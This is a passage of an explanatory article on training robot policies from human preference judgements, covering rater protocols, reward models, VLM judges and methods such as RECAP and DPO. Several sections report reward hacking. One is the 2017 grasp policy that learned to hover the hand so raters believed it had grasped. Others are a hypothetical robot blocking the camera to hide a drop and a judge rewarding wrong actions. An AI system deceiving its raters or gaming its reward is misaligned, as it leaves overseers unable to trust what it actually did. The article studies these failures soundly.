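Teaching people how to teach has worked elsewhere. Cakmak and Thomaz found that everyday teachers fell short of the best strategy for teaching a robot a concept, but taught much faster when they used it. Judging how a task was done is less clear-cut, because there is no points table for gentleness to check a rater's answers against. A developer who trains raters too closely may end up collecting the developer's own opinions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite studies in which people overrode their own judgements because they believed their answers would shape a learning system, so it's worth deciding in advance what to tell raters about how their answers will be used.

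### What a rater can't see or feel

Even careful, consistent raters can be wrong. The standard example comes from the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. People judged it from video, and the policy learned to hover the hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. According to OpenAI's account, the team added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

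More raters wouldn't have helped, because everyone watching from that camera would have made the same mistake. The 10% error rate that Christiano and colleagues built into their formula wouldn't have helped either, because it only accounts for random mistakes. A policy trained on such judgements gets better at misleading the raters. A household robot could learn in the same way to block the camera's view while it drops a plate the last two centimetres.

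Woods, Walters and colleagues found in *Methodological Issues in HRI* (2006) that video can replace a live robot for some questions, such as which direction it should approach from. But Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues found in *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (2011) that people were more likely to follow a robot's odd request to put some books in a rubbish bin when the robot was in the room than when it was on a screen. Someone who watches a video and rates a robot's request as easy to refuse may therefore underestimate the pressure that a person beside the robot would feel.

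Touch is even harder for an outside observer to judge. For *Touched by a Robot* (2011), Chen, King and colleagues had a robotic nurse wipe the forearms of 56 people. The movement was the same for everyone, but people responded more favourably when the robot said it was cleaning their skin than when it said it was comforting them. A rater would not have seen the difference in a silent video or in force-sensor readings.

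When a robot supports or carries someone, that person has the best evidence of how well it is doing so. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2020), people walked in a motorised leg exoskeleton, compared each gait with the previous one, and could suggest changes such as a longer step. An onlooker can see whether the wearer stumbles, but not whether a strap digs in or a step feels as though it will end in a fall. However, wearers have to compare gaits from memory, and each new comparison takes more walking. The trials were also small and used able-bodied people, whose idea of a comfortable step may differ from that of someone who can't walk unaided.

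### A protocol for comparing recordings

A team collecting pairwise choices about the soup robot could work as follows.

1. Film every attempt from at least two positions, one close enough to show the bowl meeting the table and one at the eye level of the person being served. Play the recordings at normal speed with the sound on, since fast-forwarding hides jerks and silence hides bangs. Ask some of the people who were actually served as well, and rely on video raters only for questions on which the two groups agree.

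2. Show whole attempts from the same starting arrangement where they are short enough. For longer tasks, cut both recordings at the same stage, such as from lifting the bowl to letting go of it. Keep a second or two after the release so that raters can see whether the soup slops.

3. Offer "about the same" and "can't tell" as separate answers. Knox and colleagues record a tie as half a choice for each clip, which pushes the reward model to give them equal scores. "Can't tell" more often points to a blocked view, so leave those pairs out of the training data and move the camera.

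4. Ask for a reason in a few words on about one pair in five. If the question was which robot was more careful and the reasons mention only whether the soup arrived, raters are judging the outcome and the question needs rewording.

5. Repeat about one pair in ten later in the session, with left and right swapped. Twenty repeats are too few to judge one rater, since an estimate of self-agreement around 76% would typically be off by about ten percentage points. Two hundred repeats across ten raters would reduce that to about three. The result also limits what to expect of the reward model. If every pair is equally hard, someone who repeats 76% of their answers is giving their more usual answer about 86% of the time, and no reward model could predict their choices more accurately than that.

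## Turning judgements into a reward

A single overall choice between two attempts doesn't show which qualities mattered to the person choosing. Suppose a robot plates toast twice. Attempt A was quick, but the robot held the toast in its gripper, so the attempt scores 1.2 for speed and −0.5 for hygiene. Attempt B was slower and cleaner, and scores 0.4 for speed and 1.0 for hygiene. For someone who cares equally about the two qualities, the scores add up to 0.7 for A and 1.4 for B. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that person picks A 33% of the time. Someone in a hurry might give speed three times the weight. The totals then become 3.1 and 2.2, and that person picks A 71% of the time.

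| Question | Score for A | Score for B | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which was faster? | 1.2 | 0.4 | 69% |
| Which was more hygienic? | −0.5 | 1.0 | 18% |
| Which was better overall? (equal weights) | 0.7 | 1.4 | 33% |
| Which was better overall? (speed counts three times) | 3.1 | 2.2 | 71% |

If half the raters are of each type, A wins about 52% of the overall comparisons. The reward model then learns that the attempts are almost equally good, and more comparisons from the same mix of people won't change that. Both types of rater would give the same answers if asked separately about speed and hygiene, and a developer could later choose how much weight to give each.

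### Letting raters name the qualities

In June 2026, Torne and colleagues at Stanford University introduced Freeform Preference Learning, a method based on this idea. A rater watches two attempts side by side, types in the qualities worth comparing, and marks which attempt was better on each quality or whether they were equal. For the toast task, raters used 41 different labels, many of them different wordings for the same few qualities.

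One reward model handles all the labels. It is a VLM that receives frames from two cameras along with a question such as "What is the score for hygiene?", and outputs a number. Because the label is ordinary text, what the network learns about "fast" can also improve its scores for "speed". A separate reward model for each label would lose that benefit. For a pair of attempts that a rater compared on $K$ axes, the training loss is

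$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(\tau_k^{+} \mid l_k)\, -\, r(\tau_k^{-} \mid l_k)\right)}}$$

Here $l_k$ is the text of the $k$-th label, $\tau_k^{+}$ is the attempt the rater preferred on that axis, and $\tau_k^{-}$ is the other one. If a rater prefers A on speed and B on hygiene, the scores in the table give a loss of 0.37 + 0.20 = 0.57. Torne and colleagues leave ties out of the training data.

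The reward model scores each moment of an attempt using everything the cameras have recorded so far, then adds up the scores. In one recording of a robot laying a table, the score for placing each item rose at about the time the robot put that item down. By contrast, the scores from a reward model trained on overall verdicts showed a large spike near the end, when the robot had not just finished anything. This is only one example, but the timing matters because a policy learns faster when the reward comes close to the movement being rewarded.

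Torne and colleagues then trained a VLA to imitate all the recordings, good and bad, with each recording's scores written into its instruction. They rescaled the scores so that 0 was average for an axis and 1 was one standard deviation above average. An unhygienic attempt might therefore carry the instruction to plate the toast, followed by "hygiene: -2.1". The policy's loss for one recording is

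$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi\big(a_t \mid s_t,\, l_1, r_1, \ldots, l_K, r_K\big)$$

where $a_t$ is the recorded movement at time $t$, $s_t$ is what the robot sensed, and $r_k$ is the recording's score on axis $k$. The policy learns which movements go with which scores, and an operator can then ask for high ones. The team can also record the new policy at work, collect more judgements and repeat the process.

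They tested the method with a Franka arm on four tasks: laying a table, plating toast with a spatula, folding shorts, and putting a cube in one of three bowls. The table below gives success rates from 20 attempts per method on each task.

| Method | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the demonstrations | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Imitating the demonstrations and later successes | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
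| Overall verdicts, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall verdicts, about as many labels | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Freeform Preference Learning | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

The average gain over the next-best method was 38 percentage points. Extra labels don't explain it, because collecting about five times as many overall verdicts barely helped. (For the shorts, matching the number of labels was impractical, so the team spent more rating time on the overall verdicts instead.) The cube task inflates the gain somewhat, because it tested whether an operator could choose the bowl by changing the requested scores. The other methods don't allow this, so they did about as well as chance. Without that task, the gain is 33 points. The result for the shorts is the least certain, since 55% against 30% in 20 attempts each could be luck.

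Torne and colleagues let raters choose their own axes only for the toast task and fixed the axes in advance for the other three, so most of the evidence supports asking separate questions, and much less supports letting raters write the questions. They also report that as the robot got better at folding shorts, raters moved from judging whether it made each fold to judging wrinkles and alignment. They present this as a benefit of free choice, although the paper's appendix lists the axes for the shorts as fixed.

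The results are also mostly success rates, which show little about how the robot did the task. Torne and colleagues observed that policies trained only on success put the tableware in the right places but often dropped the plates. Errors in the formality of the table setting fell to zero over several rounds of training, but they reported no separate measure of how gently the robot put things down.

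In simulation, the method's lead was sometimes small. On a task of putting two objects into the right boxes in the right order, it succeeded 84% of the time, against 79% with the larger set of overall verdicts. With standard errors of nine and six points, that difference could easily be chance. A third version used the detailed reward model but averaged its scores into one number, which set how strongly the policy imitated each recording, and it succeeded 18% of the time. On this task, writing scores into the instruction seems to have mattered more than splitting up the judgement.

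Separate axes helped more in a test of placing a nut on a peg. The demonstrations included fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. When asked for both speed and the right peg, the policy trained on separate axes took 253 time steps on average, while one trained on overall verdicts took 392. The policy with separate axes had combined the speed of the fast left-peg demonstrations with the target of the right-peg ones. When the researchers changed the requested scores, the same policy also placed the nut on the left peg every time.

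A household could use this kind of steering to ask for speed at breakfast and care with the good plates, without retraining the robot. But the operator has to request scores similar to those in the training data, which would contain nothing like an attempt five standard deviations above average on every axis. The operator can also steer a policy only along the axes it was trained on. Torne and colleagues leave choosing the scores automatically to future work.

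### When a reward model learns the wrong cause

A reward model can predict every training judgement correctly for the wrong reason. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants a robot to pick up a box large enough for toys. Every comparison happens to show a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large box. A reward model that has learned to prefer red makes no mistakes until it compares a large blue box with a small red one. Researchers call this causal confusion. Hwang and colleagues credit Tien and colleagues (2023) with showing that reward models often rely on such coincidences. The Franka reward model that relied on the appearance of the arm and background may have had the same problem.

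Stated reasons can help to rule out the coincidences. Hwang and colleagues represent a trajectory $\tau$ as a list of numbers, $\phi(\tau)$, and use a language model to represent the rater's reason in the same way, as $\psi$. They then split the trajectory's numbers into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

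The reward is the sum of the two parts' contributions, $r = \phi_{\parallel}\cdot\theta + \phi_{\perp}\cdot\theta$, where $\theta$ represents the written task. Training requires the first contribution to explain the rater's choice between two attempts. The stricter version also penalises any difference between the attempts in the second contribution. A looser version requires only that the attempts differ more in the first contribution than in the second.

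In a toy example, two numbers represent each trajectory, the first for size and the second for colour. The reason points along size, and $\theta = (1, 1)$, so the reward is the sum of the two numbers. Picking up the large red box is $(3, 2)$ and picking up the small blue box is $(1, -2)$, so their rewards are 5 and −1. Colour accounts for four of the six points between them. With the colours swapped, the large blue box scores 3 − 2 = 1 and the small red box scores 1 + 2 = 3, so the small box wrongly gets the higher reward. If training removes the colour difference, the large box scores 3 and the small box scores 1, whichever is red. Real representations have many more numbers, and none is labelled as colour.

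The researchers tested the method on simulated tasks with a larger and a smaller cube. In the version with camera images, an ordinary reward model for a picking task was right on 83% of test pairs when the colours followed the training pattern. When the researchers swapped the colours, its accuracy fell to 17%, far worse than guessing. Training on four tasks, two with a larger red cube and two with a larger blue one, raised accuracy with swapped colours to 53%. Adding reasons to the same four tasks raised it to 96%.

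How the training uses the reason also matters. In a version where the model received positions instead of images, an ordinary model trained on two tasks got 60% of colour-swapped picking pairs right. Adding the reason as one more thing to predict raised this to 62%, while using the reason to split the trajectory raised it to 82%. The split method still reached 78% with reasons for only a quarter of the pairs. That is encouraging for a team that follows the collection protocol above and asks raters to explain one answer in five.

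However, a program, rather than a person, gave all these judgements and reasons. It always preferred the larger cube and correctly gave size as the reason. In other tests, it drew reasons from the components of a known reward. People's reasons are less reliable. Someone might say they liked how careful a robot was when they really liked how slow it was, and the method would then build that mistake into the reward. Where practical, varying irrelevant features is a safer first step. A team can film good and bad attempts with the same plates, in the same light and against the same background, so that none of these predicts which attempt raters prefer.

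People can also comment on something the robot hasn't tried yet. In *From Words To Rewards*, Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026) asked 26 people to guide a simulated agent across a grid, along a path that only the people could see. Some chose the better of two routes. Others wrote comments such as "Go above the clock", which a language model turned into good or bad labels for individual squares. Each square started with an estimated 50% chance of being on the path, and one good label raised that to 75%.

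After four rounds of feedback, agents trained on comments strayed less from the path than those trained on choices, but only when people had been told how to phrase their feedback. Without instructions, people mentioned things that the language model had no information about, such as the star marking the end of the path. A robot team could avoid some of these mismatches by giving raters names for the objects and stages in a recording. The team would still have to test the method on a robot, where "too rough" could refer to any of several hundred moments.

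### Teaching the vision network what matters

Conventional preference training uses the same comparisons to teach a network which parts of an image matter to people and how to score them. In 2024, Tian and colleagues reduced the number of labels they needed by using people's judgements only for the first of these. In one of their tasks, a robot had learned from varied demonstrations to pick up a bag of crisps, and it often squeezed the middle. The user wanted it to hold the bag by the edge so that the crisps stayed whole. A vision network trained on general images may represent the two grasps almost identically.

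The person ranks three videos. The method treats one as a reference, $i$, and infers from the ranking which of the other two, $j$ and $k$, is closer to it in the qualities that matter. Training adjusts the vision network so that distances between its representations of the videos fit the person's answers:

$$P(j \text{ is closer to } i \text{ than } k \text{ is}) = \frac{e^{-d(i,j)}}{e^{-d(i,j)} + e^{-d(i,k)}}$$

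This is the Bradley-Terry formula with negative distances in place of scores. If the network puts $j$ at a distance of 1 from the reference and $k$ at a distance of 3, the formula gives an 88% chance that the person considers $j$ closer. A person who cares about the crisps would judge two edge grasps to be closer to each other than to a squeeze in the middle, even if the lighting differed between the two edge grasps.

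Once the network has learned what matters, the reward needs no further training. It measures how closely the frames of a new attempt match those of an attempt the person liked, using optimal transport, which matches two sets of items so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. Tian and colleagues used this reward to rank many more attempts automatically, then trained the policy on those rankings with DPO. They needed only 20 human rankings per task, a fifth of what they would otherwise have used and about a tenth of a day's work at their pace.

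The automatic rankings repeat any mistake in the 20 human ones. The reward is also higher for whatever resembles the preferred examples, so a good grasp that looks different from all of them could score badly. And because the method combines all the qualities into one distance, an operator can't later ask for more speed and less care.

### Reward models for any task

Most of these methods need new judgements for each task. Training on stated reasons as well as judgements can reduce that need a little. In simulation, Hwang and colleagues trained a reward model this way on three tasks, and it then judged 66% of pairs correctly on a related fourth task, against 55% for a model trained without reasons. Several teams have tried to avoid new judgements altogether by training a VLM to judge a robot's attempt at any task from a video and a written instruction. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues,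 2026) trained one to give scores from 1 to 5. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained another to track progress moment by moment and to compare attempts. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) combined scores with comparisons. It takes fewer resources to use an existing VLM as the rater and train a small reward model for each task, as *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) did.

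| System | Training data | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | 45,072 recordings with scores | A final scene that fits the instruction |
| Robometer | More than a million recordings from 21 robots | Steady progress and a successful finish |
| TrustRoboReward | 181,692 judgements from GPT-5-mini | Progress, and correct answers about the video |
| CoRe | 150 to 500 VLM comparisons per task | Getting closer to the goal, plus a reward written in code |

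Recordings of failure are hard to find because most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations, so Lee and colleagues made failures from successful recordings. They kept a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot but changed the instruction to cleaning the pot, so the same movement counted as a failure. They also cut videos short, so that the robot appeared to stop partway. Without these invented failures, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale.

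Their larger model had an average error of 0.67 points on 2,831 test recordings that people had checked. The average error was 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics. These comparison models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. All of them were also more accurate on some sets of recordings than others. GPT-5 was off by about 0.3 points on one set and 1.4 on another, so a model with a low average error can still be inaccurate for a particular robot and camera.

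Small differences in accuracy can matter a great deal in training. Lee and colleagues used each judge to train a real robot arm on two tasks and then tested it 20 times on each:

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The person gave a point for success and nothing for failure, yet trained the robot better than either automatic judge did. The advantage over RoboReward is unclear on the drawer task, where the difference between 18 successes and 16 could easily be due to chance.

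Liang and colleagues made more use of comparisons. They paired successful attempts with failed ones at the same task, paired videos of different tasks and asked which fitted the instruction, and ran parts of successful videos backwards so that the robot seemed to undo its work. Nobody had to rate these pairs, because the correct answer followed from how the researchers made them. The comparisons let the model learn from failed attempts that had no record of how far the robot got.

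The researchers measured how well each model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in recordings from places and camera angles absent from the training data. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 on average for a random one. Robometer scored 0.64, which means that it put 82% of pairs in the right order if there were no ties. The better version of RoboReward scored 0.50. A version of Robometer trained on progress alone scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and also adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

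Robometer's rewards also worked better in training, raising a real robot's success rate on one task from 20% to 85% in under 45 minutes, while RoboReward's raised it to 55%. Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which taught the robot to repeat the mistake. People still had to put the objects back between attempts.

### When scores and comparisons disagree

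An automatic judge can give contradictory judgements. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini both to score attempts and to compare them, the scores ranked the two attempts in the opposite order from the comparison in about 20% of pairs in the training data. A model trained on both would get opposite training signals about the same recordings. In a separate check, the comparisons matched human ratings better than the scores did, so the researchers kept the comparisons and changed the scores as little as possible to fit them.

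Suppose four attempts have scores of 2, 1, 5 and 3, and the comparisons rank them from worst to best as the second, fourth, first and third. In that order, the scores are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The middle two are the wrong way round, so the method replaces both with their average, 2.5, and rounds up to give 1, 3, 3 and 5. Wang and colleagues prove that averaging, before the rounding, always brings the scores closer to the true ones if the comparisons are right. But GPT-5-mini matched human labels on only about 82% of comparisons between attempts, and a wrong comparison can make a correct score worse.

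The corrected training data had no reversals, but the trained model still gave contradictory answers on about 28% of test pairs. On 1,000 examples, its comparisons correlated with human judgements at 0.55 and its scores at 0.42, slightly ahead of RoboReward's 0.49 and 0.38. A correlation of 0.55 is useful for sorting a large set of recordings, but it is low enough that a policy could find many behaviours that the judge rates highly and people don't. The researchers tested the judge in training on generated videos of robots, not physical robots. Human annotators preferred the results to those from RoboReward in about 69% of 68 comparisons.

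### Progress or manner

These judges mostly measure whether a robot is completing its task. The RoboReward scale defines every score by the final state, so a robot that yanks a drawer open gets the same 5 as one that slides it open gently. Robometer's training comparisons show eight frames from each video, whatever its length. Liang and colleagues chose this so that the model would not treat a video's length as a sign of quality, but it also hides how fast the robot moved and any jolt between two frames. They acknowledge that their model cannot detect contact forces or the stability of a grasp until the effects become visible, and that they did not train it to recognise dangerous situations.

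CoRe comes closer to judging how a robot does a task, at least in one example. If a language model writes several versions of a reward for hammering a nail, and the developer keeps the one that gets the robot to drive the nail furthest, the robot may learn to strike with the hammer's handle. Ni and colleagues instead keep the version that best matches a VLM's comparisons of videos, and add a second reward learned from the same comparisons. On seven rigid-object tasks in simulation, the two rewards together led to success 99% of the time on average, against 76% for Eureka, an earlier method that uses only code written by a language model. A training run cost about 37 cents in fees for the AI models.

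The labels behind this result were less impressive. The VLM, Gemini 2.0 Flash, picked the right video in 51.5% of pairs, the wrong one in 15% and neither in 33.5%, so it was right about 77% of the time when it made a choice. The right video was the one in which the robot got further with the task, so these figures don't show whether the VLM could tell a gentle attempt from a rough one. In the main simulated tests, the learned reward could hardly have made that distinction, because the researchers made the robot's arm invisible in the images used to train it. This kept the network focused on the objects, but it also prevented the network from learning how the arm should move.

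An AI judge can score qualities of movement if someone asks about them and supplies suitable data. In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare simulated four-legged robots, from measurements rather than video, separately on how well they kept to a commanded speed, how stable they were and how smoothly they moved. The researchers trained a reward model with one output for each quality, then summed the outputs using hand-chosen weights. On flat ground the weights were 1.5 for speed, 1.0 for stability and 0.1 for smoothness. On stairs, where stumbling is a bigger risk, they raised the smoothness weight to 0.25.

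According to Chen and colleagues, the resulting policies matched or beat ones trained on an expert's handwritten reward across four types of ground. The researchers judged performance mainly by how well the robots followed commands to move and turn, so the comparison is less informative about whether the robots also walked more smoothly. Instruments can also measure all three qualities. The experiment is good evidence that separate questions work for AI raters too, but it doesn't show that a language model can judge whether a robot was considerate.

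Before using a judge, a developer can test whether its scores reflect how a robot does a task as well as the result. The test needs pairs of recordings that end in the same scene and differ only in manner. For example, one robot slides the curtains along the rail and another yanks them without breaking anything. People compare each pair first, and then the judge does. If the judge scores both attempts the same, it can still supply the outcome reward, but the qualitative reward will have to come from people.

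## Improving the robot's behaviour with the reward

A reward model can score a robot's attempts, but a training algorithm still has to use those scores to change the policy. Chatbot developers usually train their models by trial and error, with an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. After an update or two, the old answers no longer reflect what the model would write, so it has to write a new batch.

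On one robot, 500 rounds of 256 attempts, or 128,000 in total, would take 3,200 hours if each attempt lasted 60 seconds and resetting the scene took another 30. That is 400 eight-hour days. GRPO also compares several attempts from the same starting point, so someone would have to put every object back in exactly the same place. Some attempts would also break things or hurt people, a risk that the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes as different in kind from the risks of generating text.

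Developers can avoid much of this cost by moving the attempts into a simulator or by learning more from each real one.

### Practising in simulation

A simulator can run thousands of robots at once without damaging any hardware. One common procedure, described in lecture slides from Stanford (2026), trains two policies, a teacher and a student. The teacher learns by PPO and has access to information that is available only in simulation, such as the exact shape of the ground and which parts of the robot are touching it. The student learns to imitate the teacher using only readings that a real robot would have, such as its recent joint angles.

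This works well for walking. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, reports that the company Figure collected years' worth of simulated experience in a few hours, and that its real robot then walked without any adjustment. Lee adds that the approach works less well for many other tasks.

Small errors matter more when a robot handles objects. *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance* (Hughes, 2026) describes a policy that learned in simulation to pick things up. When the real table was six millimetres higher than expected, the robot lifted the object in only 36.7% of trials, and 53.3% of trials triggered a safety stop. Fitting a gripper that gives way when pressed, without retraining the policy, raised successful lifts to 63.3% of trials and cut safety stops to 16.7%. An error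 of six millimetres could also easily make a robot bang a plate down when it should set it down gently.

Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, argues that simulation will still prevail. He expects robots, like language models, to be trained first by large-scale imitation and then by reinforcement learning, which for robots would happen in simulation. Developers would build simulated copies of real places, train the policy in them and return it to the real robot. In his account, imitation taught chatbots to guess confidently when they didn't know an answer. Reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems mostly fixed this without anyone having to criticise their reasoning line by line, because a model that couldn't abandon a wrong assumption got a low score. Vedder thinks robots now have a similar reliability problem, and that people can't keep correcting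 them by hand for every new task.

The argument about cost is strong, and companies are acting on it. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) makes much the same case for simulated copies, though World Labs had just acquired a company that builds them.

The comparison with maths is less helpful for the robot's manner. A program can check the answer to a maths problem, and a simulator can check whether the curtains are closed and how hard the robot pulled, but the qualitative reward would still come from human judgements. A policy that makes ten million attempts in simulation would have far more chances than one that makes 600 to find behaviour that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. If the simulator gets contact slightly wrong, it will also give raters a slightly wrong picture of how gentle the robot is.

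### Copying the better attempts more closely

The simplest way to use real recordings is to repeat imitation learning with a weight on each one:

$$w = e^{r/\beta}$$

Here $r$ is the recording's reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts. The exact solution of the chatbot objective multiplies each old probability by this same factor, so weighted copying approximates that solution without new attempts. Weighted copying works with any policy that can learn by imitation. It also limits reward hacking, because the policy only copies movements that a robot has already made, although a faulty reward can still give the wrong movements more weight.

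Weighting recordings by reward can waste most of the data. If three recordings have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the best gets 51% of the total weight when $\beta = 1$. When $\beta = 0.2$, it gets 92%, and the policy learns almost nothing from the other two. A developer therefore has to choose between changing the policy very little and training it on only a few recordings.

### Labelling good and bad movements

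A policy can also learn from poor attempts if its input identifies them as poor. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto et al., 2025) applied this idea to a large VLA at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Its method, RECAP, first trains a value function, a network that predicts the score for the rest of an attempt from the camera images and the instruction. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The scoring deducts one point for every time step and many more for failure, so on a successful attempt the value $V$ is minus the number of steps remaining.

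The advantage of a movement is the difference between how things went and how the value function expected them to go:

$$A = -N + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot sensed at time $t$, and $N$ is the number of steps since then. Counting in seconds, suppose the value function predicts that folding a shirt will take another 60 seconds, and ten seconds later it predicts another 45. The advantage is −10 − 45 + 60 = 5, so the robot has gained five seconds. If it had dropped a sleeve and the second prediction had been 58, the advantage would have been −8.

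The researchers labelled each movement "Advantage: positive" if its advantage was above a threshold for the task and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. They trained the VLA to imitate all the recordings with these labels in its input. When the robot works, the input always contains the positive label. Freeform Preference Learning conditions its policy in a similar way, but on scores for several qualities instead of RECAP's single yes-or-no label.

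On folding T-shirts and shorts, RECAP clearly beat two other methods that learned from the same data. Weighted copying produced a fairly reliable but slower robot. PPO was stable only when the researchers kept each update very small, and it had difficulty improving on the starting policy. The comparison put PPO at a disadvantage because it works best with fresh attempts. PPO also requires the probability of each movement, which is difficult to calculate for the many VLAs that use flow matching, a method that turns random numbers into a movement through a series of small refinements.

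RECAP needed few enough attempts to be practical on real robots. For the T-shirts and shorts, four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, with no human corrections, and throughput (successes per hour) rose by 50%. Assembling boxes took 960 attempts a round, some with human corrections. Throughput on that task fell after the first round but reached twice its starting level after the second. On espresso and varied laundry, training on data from the robot's own attempts more than doubled throughput and roughly halved failures. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a large policy without a simulator, at least on tasks that a person can score.

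RECAP can remove a bad habit from the way a robot does a task if the definition of success rules that habit out. In one test, the robot often folded a shirt with the collar facing down, so the researchers counted only folds with the collar up as successes. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

Apart from success, RECAP rewards only speed. Raters judged several aspects of each attempt, but the researchers merged their answers into one success label. If a robot takes three extra seconds to lower a cup gently, the movement's advantage falls by three seconds, and RECAP may label the movement negative. A developer could offset this by also rewarding the quality of the movement at each step. Human corrections could also teach rough handling, because RECAP labels them all as positive, even when the operator gripped too hard. An operator can also exaggerate the difference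 between positive and negative behaviour while the robot is running, but Amin and colleagues warn that doing this strongly can make its movements aggressive.

Other teams have since adapted the method. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) applies it to a shop humanoid that runs a different model, GR00T. *ALIGN* (2026) trains a network to predict the label directly, rather than estimating a continuous score and then applying a threshold.

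Physical Intelligence's next model, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), again took human judgements of quality as input. It is a single VLA trained on good demonstrations, poor ones, failures and attempts by earlier models, including those that π∗0.6 made during its training. People scored the overall quality of recordings from 1 to 5 and marked the stretches that contained mistakes. The researchers used the length of each recording to measure speed. These labels went into the prompt, so an instruction to peel vegetables might continue "Speed: 8000. Quality: 5. Mistake: false", where 8000 is a number of time steps. When running the trained model, the researchers always requested quality 5, no mistakes and a speed that only the fastest 15% or so of the recordings had matched.

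Without any further training for each task, π0.7 performed about as well as the separate π∗0.6 models for espresso, boxes and laundry, and had higher throughput on boxes and varied laundry. A version trained without the speed, quality and mistake labels did worse on all of these tasks. This is good evidence that rough labels from people let a policy learn from bad recordings without copying them. It is weaker evidence about how the robot carries out a task, since the researchers measured success and throughput. A single quality score can't distinguish a careful attempt from a tidy one. Ai and colleagues note that faster attempts often had fewer mistakes, which is plausible for folding laundry but less so for carrying a full bowl of soup.

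### Training directly on pairs

DPO needs neither a reward model nor a value function. It takes a preferred trajectory $\tau^+$ and a rejected one $\tau^-$, and adjusts the policy $\pi$ relative to its starting version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta d}}, \qquad d = \log \frac{\pi(\tau^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^+)} - \log \frac{\pi(\tau^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^-)}$$

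If training has doubled the probability of the preferred trajectory and halved that of the rejected one, then $d = \log 4$. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives an 80% chance that the person prefers the first trajectory, and the loss is 0.22. For a robot, $\log \pi(\tau)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the movements in the trajectory.

An early example for VLAs was *GRAPE* (2024), which Amin and colleagues describe as using DPO to improve picking and placing, based on human preferences between the VLA's own attempts. Tian and colleagues also used DPO that year. DPO is attractive because the developer can collect one set of pairs and train on it much as in imitation learning.

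DPO handles long tasks badly because it treats each trajectory as a unit. If a robot lays a table perfectly and then drops the last fork, the loss lowers the probability of every movement in that attempt, including the good ones. Only a large number of varied pairs would average this out. Showing raters short, matching stages of the task helps, but then the developer has to cut the recordings into those stages. DPO is also hard to use with flow matching, because it needs the same probabilities as PPO. Newer variants for flow-matching models approximate the probability by measuring how accurately the model reconstructs a movement from noise.

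### Adding a small correction

Retraining a whole VLA on a few hundred attempts can damage skills it already has. A developer can instead freeze the VLA and train a much smaller network to adjust its movements. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) did this for four jobs that needed great precision: driving a screw, fastening a zip tie, plugging in a charger, and plugging in an Ethernet cable.

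The frozen VLA proposes a short sequence of movements, $\tilde a$. The small network receives this proposal and a compressed summary of the VLA's internal state, and outputs its own sequence, $a$. A second small network, $Q$, estimates how likely $a$ is to lead to success. Training minimises

$$-Q(x, a) + \beta \lVert a - \tilde a \rVert^2$$

where $x$ is the summary of the situation. The second term penalises moving far from the VLA's proposal, much as the chatbot penalty does for the starting model. When the researchers removed it, performance on the Ethernet task fell more than when they removed any other part of the method.

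Training took 400 to 1,000 attempts per task, which produced 15 minutes to five hours of robot data. Success at driving the screw rose from 20% to 65%. Most of the elapsed time produced no useful data. On the Ethernet task, the first five minutes of useful data took about 40 minutes to collect. A person also had to decide when the small network should take over from the VLA and mark each attempt as a success or failure.

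The Ethernet robot became faster than the people who had demonstrated the task, with half of its insertions quicker than any of theirs. When it missed the socket, it kept pressing and wiggled the plug until it went in, which none of the demonstrators had done. That works well for a plug, but the robot would have earned the same reward for pushing a spoon into someone's mouth that way. A small correction can still greatly change how a robot carries out a task, and nobody was scoring that here.

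### Peeling with a knife

The peeling study by Lin and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley is the clearest case of a correction trained on human judgements of quality. The researchers fixed a knife to a robot arm with two cameras and a force sensor at its wrist. A person steered the arm through 150 strokes on apples and 200 on potatoes, and the researchers then trained a policy to imitate these strokes.

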